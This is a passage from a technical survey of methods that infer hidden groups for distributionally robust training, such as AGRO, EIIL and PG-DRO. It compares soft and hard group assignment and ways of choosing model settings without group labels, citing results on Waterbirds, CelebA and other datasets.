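An opponent that sees only the inputs cannot use that rule, because it must treat examples with the same input alike and can respond only to their average loss. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, with a loss of 3.0 on those examples and 0.1 on the others, an unrestricted opponent with a minimum share of 5% finds a loss of 3.0. An opponent limited to inputs finds a loss of about 0.05 × 3.0 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.245 in every group it can form, so it has no higher-loss group to select.

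*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) defines hidden groups this way. The same photograph or patient record rarely occurs twice, so the average loss at an input has to be estimated from similar inputs, which works only if that average changes smoothly with the input. This definition also leaves some real groups out of the guarantee. For instance, the method cannot distinguish patients whose illness leaves no trace in their records from healthy people.

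*Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, by Setlur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), keeps the class label but limits how much information about an example the group rule may use. Separating land from water backgrounds within a class takes little information, whereas picking out scattered images takes much more. The groups this limit allows are close to what a developer usually means by a hidden group, but the method leaves open how much information to allow. A tight limit could exclude a real group with a complicated definition, and a loose one brings back the problems of CVaR.

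Two recent papers restrict the opponent in other ways, but with the groups already given. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes group DRO with a parameter that controls how far the group weights may move from an equal split. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) lets the opponent move the data onto a new set of points only if all pairwise distances stay the same. If n points are the right distance apart only when they come from one group, the opponent has to choose a whole group. The paper proves that this recovers group DRO for groups of equal size. Someone still has to build the groups into the distances, so the result connects two kinds of robust training but doesn't provide a way to find groups.

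### AGRO: a network that assigns the groups

ARL's opponent describes one group. AGRO, the method of Paranjape and colleagues, uses a "grouper" network that divides each example's membership among several. The grouper has a single small hidden layer, and for each example it takes four inputs:

- features from a general pretrained network
- features from the same kind of network after training on the task
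- the class label
- the class probabilities from a model that did not train on the example

In principle, the game alternates between two kinds of round. In one, the grouper stays fixed while the task model lowers the loss of the worst groups. In the other, the task model stays fixed while the grouper changes the memberships to raise that loss. The version in the experiments is much shorter:

1. Train a task model for about three epochs with random groups, which amounts to ERM.
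2. Compute the four inputs, cluster the examples, and train the grouper to reproduce the clusters.
3. Train the grouper against the fixed task model for one to five epochs.
4. Train the task model in full, with the grouper's soft memberships as groups.

In the last step, AGRO gives a weight of 1/α (5 when α = 0.2) to the highest-loss groups that together make up a fraction α of the data, and 0.1 to the others. More rounds brought no gains, and each would have required computing the features again for the new model. Switching between the two networks after every batch lowered worst-group accuracy. So in practice AGRO searches for groups once and then trains on the result, much like the methods that start from an error set.

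Step 2 uses clustering because a grouper with random starting values puts every example in the same group. The task model then trains for only one group, whose loss is the average loss, and the method becomes ERM. Worst-off DRO fails in the same way without its size constraint. AGRO's published algorithm sums P_ig · ℓ_i within each group without dividing by the group's size. For the six examples, the total is 3.0 if a group contains only the two with the highest losses and 4.0 if it contains all six, even though the average falls from 1.5 to 0.67.

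The starting clusters come from DOMINO, a tool for finding systematic errors. It fits a mixture model jointly to the features, class labels and predictions, so each cluster contains similar examples that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Some clusters already have much higher losses than others, which gives the grouper a useful starting point. Dividing the loss by group size would remove the incentive to merge everything, but the grouper would then need a minimum group size to keep it from isolating a few examples.

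While training the grouper, the algorithm gives the worst groups a weight of α and the others a weight of 1, and the grouper raises the weighted total. Taken literally, this rewards moving examples out of the worst groups, but Paranjape and colleagues say the aim is to make those groups worse.

Even a small grouper could learn to sort examples by loss, because the class label and the held-out probabilities together determine the held-out model's loss on each example. The clustered start and the short training presumably limit this. With too many groups, the noise returns. With 500 groups on CelebA, one group collected photographs of a single red-haired celebrity whom the dataset labels as blond and the model had correctly classified as "not blond". The main experiments used between 6 and 24 groups.

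### EIIL: memberships that expose an unstable feature

The opponent in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) looks for two groups, or environments, in which the same prediction means different things, rather than for groups with a high loss.

It borrows a penalty from *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which trains a model on known environments. The penalty tests whether one model suits all of them. It multiplies the model's raw output by a number w, set to 1, and measures how quickly each environment's loss would change if w changed. A steep slope means that the environment's loss would fall if the predictions were more or less confident, depending on the slope's sign. If every slope is zero, no such adjustment would lower the loss in any environment.

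A bird classifier that uses only the background shows how this works. It gives 95% probability to the class that the background suggests, and it is right 95% of the time. The raw output behind that probability is 2.94. Raising w makes every prediction more confident, which helps on the images the model gets right and hurts on the others:

| Images | Share of the data | Average slope of the loss |
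|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with the bird | 95% | −0.15 |
| Background disagrees | 5% | +2.80 |
| All images | 100% | 0 |

The two effects cancel over the whole dataset and nearly cancel in each of two random halves. If one environment contains the agreeing images and the other contains the disagreeing ones, both slopes are far from zero. IRM changes the model to flatten the slopes, while EIIL keeps the reference model fixed and changes the environments to make them as steep as possible.

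EIIL's search gives each training example a probability of belonging to the first environment and adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps (20,000 on Waterbirds). Soft assignment is used only to make this gradient search possible. After the search, EIIL randomly assigns each example to one of two environments according to its probability. A new model then trains from scratch on the two resulting sets, using IRM or group DRO.

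For a classifier with two classes and the usual loss, the penalty this search maximizes is largest when one environment contains exactly the model's mistakes, which is the error set of Just Train Twice. This is because the slope is negative on every example the model gets right and positive on every example it gets wrong. A search that stops early may give a less clear-cut split. On CivilComments, the faster version of the search that Creager and colleagues used consistently split the comments into errors and correct answers.

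That dataset also shows that a method can improve worst-group accuracy without finding the groups. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with group labels. But the reference model that tuning selected gave the same answer to every comment. Its errors were all the comments in the other class, so the environments were the class labels. The improvement came from rebalancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without using any information about whom the comments mentioned.

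EIIL therefore depends on its reference model. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% when the reference model was trained for one epoch, but training that model for longer made the results worse. On digits whose colour is spurious, EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on test images with reversed colours, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM using the dataset's own environments. Those environments differ only slightly, with colour matching the label in 80% of one and 90% of the other, whereas in the ideal split for EIIL colour would match the label in all of one environment and none of the other. When the researchers reduced the label noise until shape predicted the label better than colour, EIIL discarded shape and failed, much as it did in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

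ARL and EIIL were compared directly on census data altered so that race and sex predicted income in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test. ERM scored 31.1%, ARL 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%. The comparison favours a method that looks for unstable features, because the test reverses such a feature. The settings for all three methods were also chosen by test accuracy.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) later got less encouraging results in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, where they ran EIIL on Waterbirds with a smaller network and without choosing settings by group. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land was 68.6%, below the 72.8% they measured for ERM. Training the reference model for 500 steps instead of 100 gave a slightly better validation score but very different test results, so the validation score was a poor guide to how long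 to train it.

Their own method, EDNIL, replaces the fixed reference model with a network that has one output head per environment. An example's probability of belonging to an environment depends on how well that head predicts its label, much as in ROME-EM, and training makes the heads differ from one another. The final model uses only the most likely environment for each example, so the assignment becomes hard here too. EDNIL reached 78.6% on waterbirds on land and depended less on its starting model than EIIL did.

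EDNIL also includes a penalty that stops the environments from following the class labels. On a similar version of the altered census data, it scored 77.5% on the reversed test. Without the penalty, the environments followed the class labels and accuracy dropped to 41.3%, close to ERM's 40.7%.

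## Choosing between soft and hard assignment

EIIL and EDNIL use soft memberships while searching for groups, then train the final model on hard ones, while PG-DRO and AGRO keep the probabilities through final training. To test directly whether this difference matters, one can train twice on the same group predictions, once using the probabilities and once assigning each example to its most likely group.

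### The same predictions, kept as probabilities or cut to labels

Ghosal and Li ran this comparison with group predictions from three sources: a classifier trained on group-labelled validation images, a semi-supervised classifier that also learns from unlabelled training images, and CLIP. In the table, "hard" means group DRO with each example assigned to its most likely group, and "soft" means PG-DRO. All figures are percentages.

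| Dataset | Source of group predictions | Worst group, hard | Worst group, soft | Average, hard | Average, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Supervised, all validation labels | 88.0 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Waterbirds | Supervised, 5% of labels | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Waterbirds | Semi-supervised, all labels | 89.0 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Waterbirds | Semi-supervised, 5% of labels | 87.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
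| Waterbirds | CLIP | 87.6 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| CelebA | Supervised, all validation labels | 88.6 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| CelebA | Supervised, 5% of labels | 87.5 | 89.4 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| CelebA | Semi-supervised, all labels | 89.8 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| CelebA | Semi-supervised, 5% of labels | 86.7 | 87.8 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 87.8 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

Soft assignment had higher worst-group accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the tenth. The mean gain was 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. Average accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points, but on CelebA it fell in four of five cases.

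Each soft figure is the mean of three runs, with standard deviations in worst-group accuracy of 0.5 to 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 to 1.1 on CelebA. Ghosal and Li give no spread for the hard versions with supervised or CLIP predictions. If those varied as much as the soft ones, the 95% margin of error on each difference would be 1.1 to 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 to 2.3 on CelebA. The three Waterbirds gains (3.0, 1.7 and 1.8) would exceed that margin, but the three CelebA gains (1.4, 1.9 and 1.0) would not. The consistent direction of the differences is some further evidence, but the ten rows share datasets and labels, so they are not independent tests.

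The semi-supervised rows are weaker evidence. Their hard-assignment figures are the published results of SSA, an earlier method, so other differences between the two papers may have contributed to the gap. Tuning could also matter, because Ghosal and Li list the settings they tried for PG-DRO but not for the hard versions, and on Waterbirds changing the constant C alone made a difference of 5.1 points.

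PG-DRO also beat SSA on text, with worst-group accuracies of 78.9% against 76.6% on MultiNLI and 73.6% against 69.9% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was about one percentage point higher on both. But the two methods also train their group classifiers differently, so these gains can't all be attributed to soft assignment.

A small simulation by Ghosal and Li helps explain why probabilities work better. They generated 4,000 points with two features, one tied to the class and one to a spurious attribute that matched the class 95% of the time. They trained a group classifier on 100 labelled points, then used its output both as probabilities and as hard labels. The model trained on probabilities relied more on the class feature and had higher worst-group accuracy. The group classifier was unsure about some minority points, and hard assignment turned its wrong guesses into definite labels.

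Ghosal and Li motivate soft assignment with photographs whose backgrounds contain both land and water, but there was almost no such ambiguity here. The two values of the spurious attribute were centred about 4.5 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint, so an ideal classifier would almost never confuse them. The uncertainty came from having only 100 labelled points. Soft assignment may therefore be most useful when group labels are scarce, even if every example clearly belongs to one group. But the main results do not show this consistently. With supervised predictions, cutting the labels to 5% shrank the gain on Waterbirds and slightly increased it on CelebA.

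### Why AGRO's ablation does not settle the question

Paranjape and colleagues compared AGRO's soft groups with groups from clustering, which can seem like a second piece of evidence. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on one known group, in per cent. The known group is waterbirds on land for Waterbirds and contradictions with negation words for MultiNLI.

| Groups used in training | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, known group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, known group |
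|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 86.3 | 74.0 | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Clusters of features | 84.2 | 74.1 | 94.7 | 63.9 |
| DOMINO clusters | 85.7 | 76.8 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| AGRO | 85.4 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 94.7 |
| AGRO with pretrained features | 86.0 | 80.6 | 97.7 | 96.2 |

AGRO gained 2.4 points over DOMINO clusters on MultiNLI, about as much as PG-DRO gained from soft assignment on Waterbirds. AGRO's grouper starts from the DOMINO clusters but then trains to raise the loss of the worst groups, and Paranjape and colleagues observed many examples changing groups early in that training. AGRO's final groups therefore differ from the DOMINO clusters in membership as well as in softness.

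On Waterbirds, AGRO gained 17.3 points, while both kinds of clustering did worse than using no groups. This large difference probably comes from finding better groups. To isolate the effect of soft assignment, one would retrain AGRO's final model with each example assigned only to its most likely group according to the grouper.

### What a threshold does to group averages

The same choice arises in fair lending, where it affects measurement. US credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they generally may not ask applicants their race. Regulators have therefore estimated it from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) investigates why using these estimates tended to exaggerate racial disparities.

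In their example, 100 applicants live in a high-income neighbourhood and 100 in a low-income one. Group A makes up 70% of the first and 30% of the second, and the rest are in group B. Hard assignment puts everyone in their neighbourhood's larger group. Soft assignment counts each person in the high-income neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and reverses these weights in the low-income one. The table shows the gap in approval rates between A and B, in percentage points. The soft figures are calculated from the same numbers.

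| Lending policy | True gap | Hard estimate | Soft estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone with a high income and nobody else | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve 70% of A and 80% of B at high incomes, 20% of A and 30% of B at low incomes | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Under the first policy, hard assignment moves the approved members of B into A and the rejected members of A into B, so the gap looks much larger than it is. Soft assignment gets the gap right because everyone in a neighbourhood has the same outcome. Under the second policy, B has a higher approval rate than A within each neighbourhood, but soft assignment misses this because it uses one rate for both groups.

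Chen and colleagues prove that the error in a soft group average, for large samples, is

soft average − true average = −(average covariance between membership and outcome, among people with the same proxies) / (the group's share of the population)

The proxies are the group predictor's inputs, here the neighbourhood. Soft assignment's error disappears if group membership is unrelated to the outcome once the proxies are known. Hard assignment also has this source of error, and a second that comes from outcomes varying with the predicted probability of membership.

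In about 17 million US mortgage applications, with race estimated from the census tract, hard assignment overestimated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Soft assignment underestimated these gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The hard estimate also depended heavily on the probability threshold for assigning race. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%, and tended to increase the overestimate.

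The same formula applies with loss in place of loan approval. If waterbirds that are actually on land have higher losses than other waterbirds with the same estimated probability of being on land, the covariance is positive and the soft group risk is too low, so group DRO may shift weight away from this group too soon. BARACK's proof rules this out for true probabilities given the full input and class label, but that guarantee usually doesn't hold for a predictor that uses only a postcode or a coarse cluster.

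Hard assignment can also lose a rare group altogether. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that giving each person their most likely label can bias the group counts even when the probabilities are correct, unless the predictor makes no errors. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of belonging to a group, the expected number of members is 5, but hard assignment counts none because the group is nobody's most likely label. For developers who need hard labels, the paper offers another way to choose them that can remove the bias using only the model's predictions.

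### How far wrong labels can mislead

A model may do well on a labelled group and badly on the true group the label was meant to capture. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a measure such as accuracy, this difference is at most the total variation distance between the two groups. If both groups make up the same share of the data, this distance is no larger than the proportion of the true group's members with a wrong label.

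That condition on size matters a lot for small groups. The supervised classifier in PG-DRO identified the background correctly for 92.8% of waterbirds on land and 97.1% of waterbirds on water. At those rates, hard assignment on the training data would find 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land and add 31 waterbirds on water. Only 7% of the true members would be mislabelled, but the labelled group would contain 83 images instead of 56. The total variation distance between the labelled group and the true group would be 37%, so accuracy on the two could in principle differ by up to 37 points.

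Wang and colleagues tested the soft method on census and credit data. They also tried another safeguard against wrong labels, which protects against every group distribution within a given total variation distance of the labelled group. Both met the fairness constraints on average, but the second generally made more errors because it guards against more possibilities.

Both methods produced more errors than training on the noisy labels as given, mostly because of uncertainty about the groups. With the true groups, meeting the constraints raised the error rate on the census data only from 14.47% to 14.59% and left it almost unchanged on the credit data. The soft method trains on the worst memberships consistent with the noise, so the experiment tests the effect of this caution as well as the effect of soft assignment.

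### When clustering first is wasteful

Soft and hard assignment both depend on first learning what the groups are. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, study how much error that step adds. In their model the groups are overlapping clusters, so an example's features give only a probability that it came from each cluster. They measure a group's error in two ways. The hard version counts each example's error toward its most likely group, and the soft version divides the error among the groups in proportion to their probabilities.

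The task is to make T predictions one after another, each a probability that some event will happen. Error means calibration error, the largest accumulated difference between predictions and outcomes among predictions of similar size.

The obvious method spends the first T′ rounds learning the clusters and then makes predictions for each cluster. The early rounds can add up to T′ to the error. In the case of two round, equally spread clusters, the learned boundary misplaces a share of examples proportional to 1/√T′, which adds about T/√T′ over the remaining rounds. The sum

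T′ + T/√T′

is smallest when T′ is proportional to T^(2/3), so the total error also grows as T^(2/3). The groups must be far enough apart as well. Halving the distance between the two centres multiplies the main term in the hard version's error bound by about 2.5.

Dai and colleagues build a finite set that approximates all the plausible clusterings, rather than choosing one, and make predictions that are calibrated for every one of them at once. The error then grows only as T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of predictions, and the method doesn't require the groups to be separated. Over a million predictions, ignoring constants, the error is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

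Both growth rates apply to the hard and soft versions, so the result is a reason to avoid committing to one estimated clustering, but it does not favour soft assignment over hard. Dai and colleagues give a separate reason to prefer the soft version. It offers better guarantees for small groups and still makes sense if the groups' shares of the population change. But it makes prediction harder, because the examples no longer divide into separate sets that an algorithm can handle one at a time. These results concern calibration error and are not predictions of worst-group accuracy on a dataset such as Waterbirds.

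### When probabilities make things worse

Membership probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the images with a 70% probability of belonging to a group really belong to it. If an overconfident predictor gives 99% probability to both its right and its wrong answers, the soft groups are almost the same as the hard ones, and soft assignment has little benefit. Probabilities that are spread too evenly across the groups pull each group's loss towards the average.

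The supervised classifier's 52 correct and 31 incorrect additions show how easily this can go wrong. The table compares several sets of probabilities for the group of waterbirds on land, using the same losses as before, 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water.

| Group predictions | Effective size | Group loss |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 56 | 2.00 |
| Hard labels | 83 | 1.29 |
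| Soft, 60% sure of its wrong answers and certain of the rest | 72 | 1.51 |
| The same, but with a 2% chance of land for the other waterbirds on water | 93 | 1.20 |
| A 5% chance of land for every waterbird | 56 | 0.20 |

In the third row, soft assignment improves on hard labels because the classifier is unsure when it is wrong. That advantage disappears in the fourth row because 1,026 images get a small probability that should be zero. Those images add more than 20 to the effective size but almost nothing to the total loss. Soft and hard assignment break even when this probability is about 1.3%. A developer could easily overlook an error this small when checking calibration across the whole dataset.

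Lowering the temperature, which controls how soft the probabilities are, would help here. Halving it would change a 2% probability to 0.04% and a 60% probability to 69%, and raise the group loss from 1.20 to 1.45. But if the predictor were already overconfident, a lower temperature would only bring the result closer to hard assignment.

The last row is the most awkward case because its probabilities are calibrated. About 5% of waterbirds are on land, so the group's effective size is also right. But every waterbird gets the same probability, so the group's loss is the average loss over all waterbirds. Soft assignment needs probabilities that are informative as well as calibrated. Hard assignment would do no better here, because it would leave the group empty.

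*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* tries to keep the probabilities accurate by training the group predictor together with the classifier. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted group shares and those in a small labelled sample. The penalty discourages inflated groups but can be weak for rare ones. Raising the predicted number of waterbirds on land from 56 to 93, with the landbird groups unchanged, would add only about 0.002 to the divergence. The uninformative probabilities in the last row would add essentially nothing, so matching group shares does not rule them out.

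### Conditions that favour each

Soft assignment works better when the group predictor makes a fair number of mistakes, but usually with low confidence, and assigns near-zero probabilities to clear non-members. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples may behave this way, as in Ghosal and Li's simulation. Soft assignment also suits groups so rare that they are seldom the most likely group for any example, provided the probabilities still separate likely members from unlikely ones.

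Soft assignment also helps methods that learn the groups by gradient descent, because soft assignments change smoothly. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) points out that a small change in hard assignments can suddenly change which group is worst off and make training unstable. This advantage matters less for PG-DRO, because its memberships stay fixed while the final model trains.

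Hard assignment is the better choice when the group predictor is almost always right, since the two approaches then give nearly the same result and hard groups are easier to inspect and to sample in equal numbers. It is also safer when the probabilities have no sound basis, such as those computed from distances to cluster centres or from CLIP with an arbitrary temperature, because the most likely group may still be right even if its probability is badly wrong. Bad probabilities matter most when the hidden group is a small part of its class, because small errors in the probabilities of thousands of other examples can together outweigh the group's real members.

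A compromise is to set very small probabilities to zero and keep the rest. In the Waterbirds example, a cutoff of 3% would remove the unwanted 2% probabilities and restore the group loss to 1.51. But no single cutoff is safe in every case, because the same rule would delete a group whose real members had probabilities of only 2%.

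## Choosing settings and checking the groups without group labels

Four settings depend on the true group memberships, which nobody has recorded: the cutoff for small membership probabilities, the number of groups, the reference model's stopping time and the strength of reweighting. Changing the number of groups or the stopping time can shift worst-group accuracy by several points. Weak reweighting leaves the model close to ERM, while strong reweighting can make it overfit to a few mislabelled examples. Researchers usually try many combinations of settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

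Tuning for worst-group accuracy requires the group knowledge that the method claims to do without. Someone must name the attribute and label enough examples of the rarest group to measure accuracy on it, and the search then favours settings that protect that group. Just Train Twice shows how much these labels can matter. Its published worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1%, with group labels on the validation set. Without them, *SAGE* (2026) lists 40.6%, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured 48.3%, below their 57.6% for ERM.

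Many comparisons still rely on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks the final checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that use no group labels anywhere else. This treats the methods equally but doesn't show how well they would work for a developer without group labels.

### What a change of selection rule can do

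Paranjape and colleagues tested the effect of checkpoint selection on MultiNLI. They first chose each method's checkpoint by that method's own rule, then chose again by accuracy on the known worst group, contradictions with a negation word. The table shows the percentage accuracy on that group.

| Method | Chosen by the method's own rule | Chosen by the known worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8 | 78.0 |
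| Just Train Twice | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| GEORGE | 54.3 | 76.0 |
| EIIL | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| AGRO | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Group DRO with negation labels | 84.2 | 84.2 |

GEORGE was 28 points behind AGRO when it used its own selection rule and 6 points behind when it used the group labels, so most of the gap came from selection. Using the labels also raised GEORGE's average accuracy from 58.4% to 85.4%. Its own rule had evidently picked a model that was poor overall, and checking average accuracy would have shown this. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that GEORGE had overfitted to clusters containing wrong labels. When every method used the known group for selection, plain ERM did better on that group than Just Train Twice, GEORGE or EIIL.

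AGRO keeps the checkpoint that performs best on the worst groups its own grouper has found. On this dataset, that worked as well as choosing the checkpoint using known group labels, and Paranjape and colleagues report the same for Waterbirds.

### Worst-class accuracy

Class labels are always available, so the simplest substitute is to keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues argued for this in 2023 with a benchmark of 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and over 10,000 trained models. In one test they compared rules for when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the true best moment.

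| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CivilComments | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy helps because a hidden group is often a larger part of its class than of the whole dataset. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA training images but 5.7% of the blond ones. That share is still small, which may be why this rule lost more on CelebA than on the other datasets.

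The rule looks better on Waterbirds than it would in practice, because the Waterbirds validation set has an even split of backgrounds within each class. If accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land falls by 20 points, accuracy on all waterbirds falls by 10 points on that set, but it would fall by only 1 point on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

Without group labels, several well-known methods lost their advantage. Average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. Retraining only the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class reached 66.1%. A developer with no group labels would therefore have done better on average by correcting the class imbalance than by looking for hidden groups with either method.

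Later work has kept the rule. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tests average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy as selection criteria, and uses worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing.

### The worst inferred group

A method that infers groups can also use them for validation:

1. Infer groups from the training data.
2. Assign each validation example to one of them with the same clustering or grouper.
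3. Measure every candidate model's accuracy on each inferred group.
4. Keep the candidate whose lowest group accuracy is highest.

GEORGE's failure on MultiNLI shows the danger of using the same groups for both training and model selection. If the groups reflect wrong labels or an irrelevant feature, selection will favor the model that has adapted to them most closely.

The rule also can't fairly compare different numbers of groups. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every possible group and the validation set has 200 examples. With two groups of 100, the lower of the two measured accuracies will be about 78% on average. With ten groups of 20, the lowest will be about 66%.

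### Pseudo worst-group accuracy

Garg and colleagues deal with this problem in their classification tree by measuring at the same coarse level however deep the tree is. They sort validation examples into the groups formed by the first split, placing each example according to the node the model predicts for it. The lowest accuracy among these groups is the *pseudo worst-group accuracy*, which they use to choose the depth, stopping time and other settings.

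A deeper tree is acceptable if its pseudo worst-group accuracy is at least

p − 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the best value so far and n is the number of validation examples in the worst group. With p = 0.80 and n = 50, the tolerance is 0.11, so a deeper tree passes with 0.69. With n = 500 the tolerance is only 0.035. If the tree fails the test, the method stops and returns the depth with the highest score. Small validation groups therefore make it easier for a deeper tree to pass. Garg and colleagues call this a Wilson tolerance, but the formula is the simpler normal approximation, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1.

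They checked the measure by comparing its ranking of training checkpoints with the ranking by true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on the coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on the skin lesions and 0.43 on U-MNIST. They attribute the low U-MNIST figure to digit 8 being fairly easy to learn, so that many 8s went to the easy branch. On that dataset, the rule chose the deeper tree in three of five runs, although the shallower tree had higher average worst-group accuracy (94.4% against 93.0%).

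The measure is better for ranking models than for estimating their worst-group accuracy. On CelebA it was 70% after the first split, when true worst-group accuracy was 86%. On the coloured digits it was 79%, and the true figure was 72%. One reason for the gap is that the groups depend on the model's predictions. All examples in a group have the same predicted class, so the group's accuracy is the share of those predictions that are right, whereas true worst-group accuracy is the share of a real group that the model classifies correctly.

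This difference could hide a complete failure on one group. A validation set of 1,199 images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training data would contain about 14 waterbirds on land and 875 landbirds on land. If the model mistook all 14 for easy landbirds, true worst-group accuracy would be zero, but that node's accuracy could still be about 98% because the landbirds would far outnumber the mistakes.

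### Validation on inferred environments

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use one signal for training and another for selection. Their method, EVaLS, starts from an ordinary ERM model:

1. Split the validation set at random into a retraining part and a selection part.
2. In each class of the retraining part, take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest.
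3. Retrain the model's last layer on these examples.
4. Divide the selection part into two environments with EIIL, then divide each environment by class.
5. Repeat the retraining with different values of k and other settings, and keep the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

The second step aims for a balanced mixture of minority and majority examples. Ghaznavi and colleagues work out when some choice of cutoffs can balance the groups exactly. They assume that the model's raw outputs for the two groups in a class follow normal distributions. Balance is possible if the minority's outputs are more spread out. If the majority's are more spread out, one requirement is

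(1 − ε)/ε ≤ (s₁/s₂) · exp( d² / (2(s₁² − s₂²)) )

where ε is the minority's share of the class, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the majority and minority outputs, and d is the distance between their averages. In other words, minority examples must be at least as common as majority ones somewhere on the output scale. With ε = 5%, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the averages have to be about 3.7 apart. The result doesn't provide the cutoffs, which is why EVaLS still has to choose k.

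The environments must contain different shares of the minority, but they don't have to match the true groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues call this difference the group shift, and it averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations. If a model is 95% accurate on the majority and 60% on the minority, that shift creates an accuracy gap of 10 points between the environments, which is enough to notice. On the rarer class in CivilComments, the shift was only 0.8 points, which would create a gap of 0.3 points. They therefore don't apply EVaLS to CivilComments or MultiNLI.

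On the other datasets, inferred environments worked about as well as real group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset | Selection by inferred environments | Selection by group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 89.4 ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 1.6 |
| UrbanCars | 82.1 ± 0.9 | 83.5 ± 1.7 |

CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds because, on Waterbirds, EVaLS retrains on validation images that already have balanced backgrounds. The Waterbirds results also varied far more between training runs without group labels, so a developer who trains only once could get a poor result.

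Labels for the wrong attribute can be worse than having no labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with an object to classify in the top half and a coloured digit or item of clothing in the bottom half. Both the type of picture at the bottom and its colour were spurious, but only the type had labels. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, deep feature reweighting scored about 35 points lower with the available labels than with labels for both attributes. EVaLS did better with settings chosen using inferred environments than with settings chosen using the labelled attribute.

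### No, partial and complete knowledge of the groups

Gourabathina and colleagues varied how much the developer knew about the groups when choosing settings. With no knowledge, they chose settings by worst-class accuracy. With partial knowledge, they used groups based on one attribute but tested on others as well. With complete knowledge, they used every group in the test. The table compares no knowledge with complete knowledge for Just Train Twice (JTT) and their own method, MARLA, on six of their seven datasets. GRACE is a registry of heart patients, and MIMIC-IV contains intensive-care records. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

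| Dataset | ERM, no knowledge | JTT, no knowledge | JTT, complete | MARLA, no knowledge | MARLA, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3 | 67.2 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 69.7 | 69.6 |

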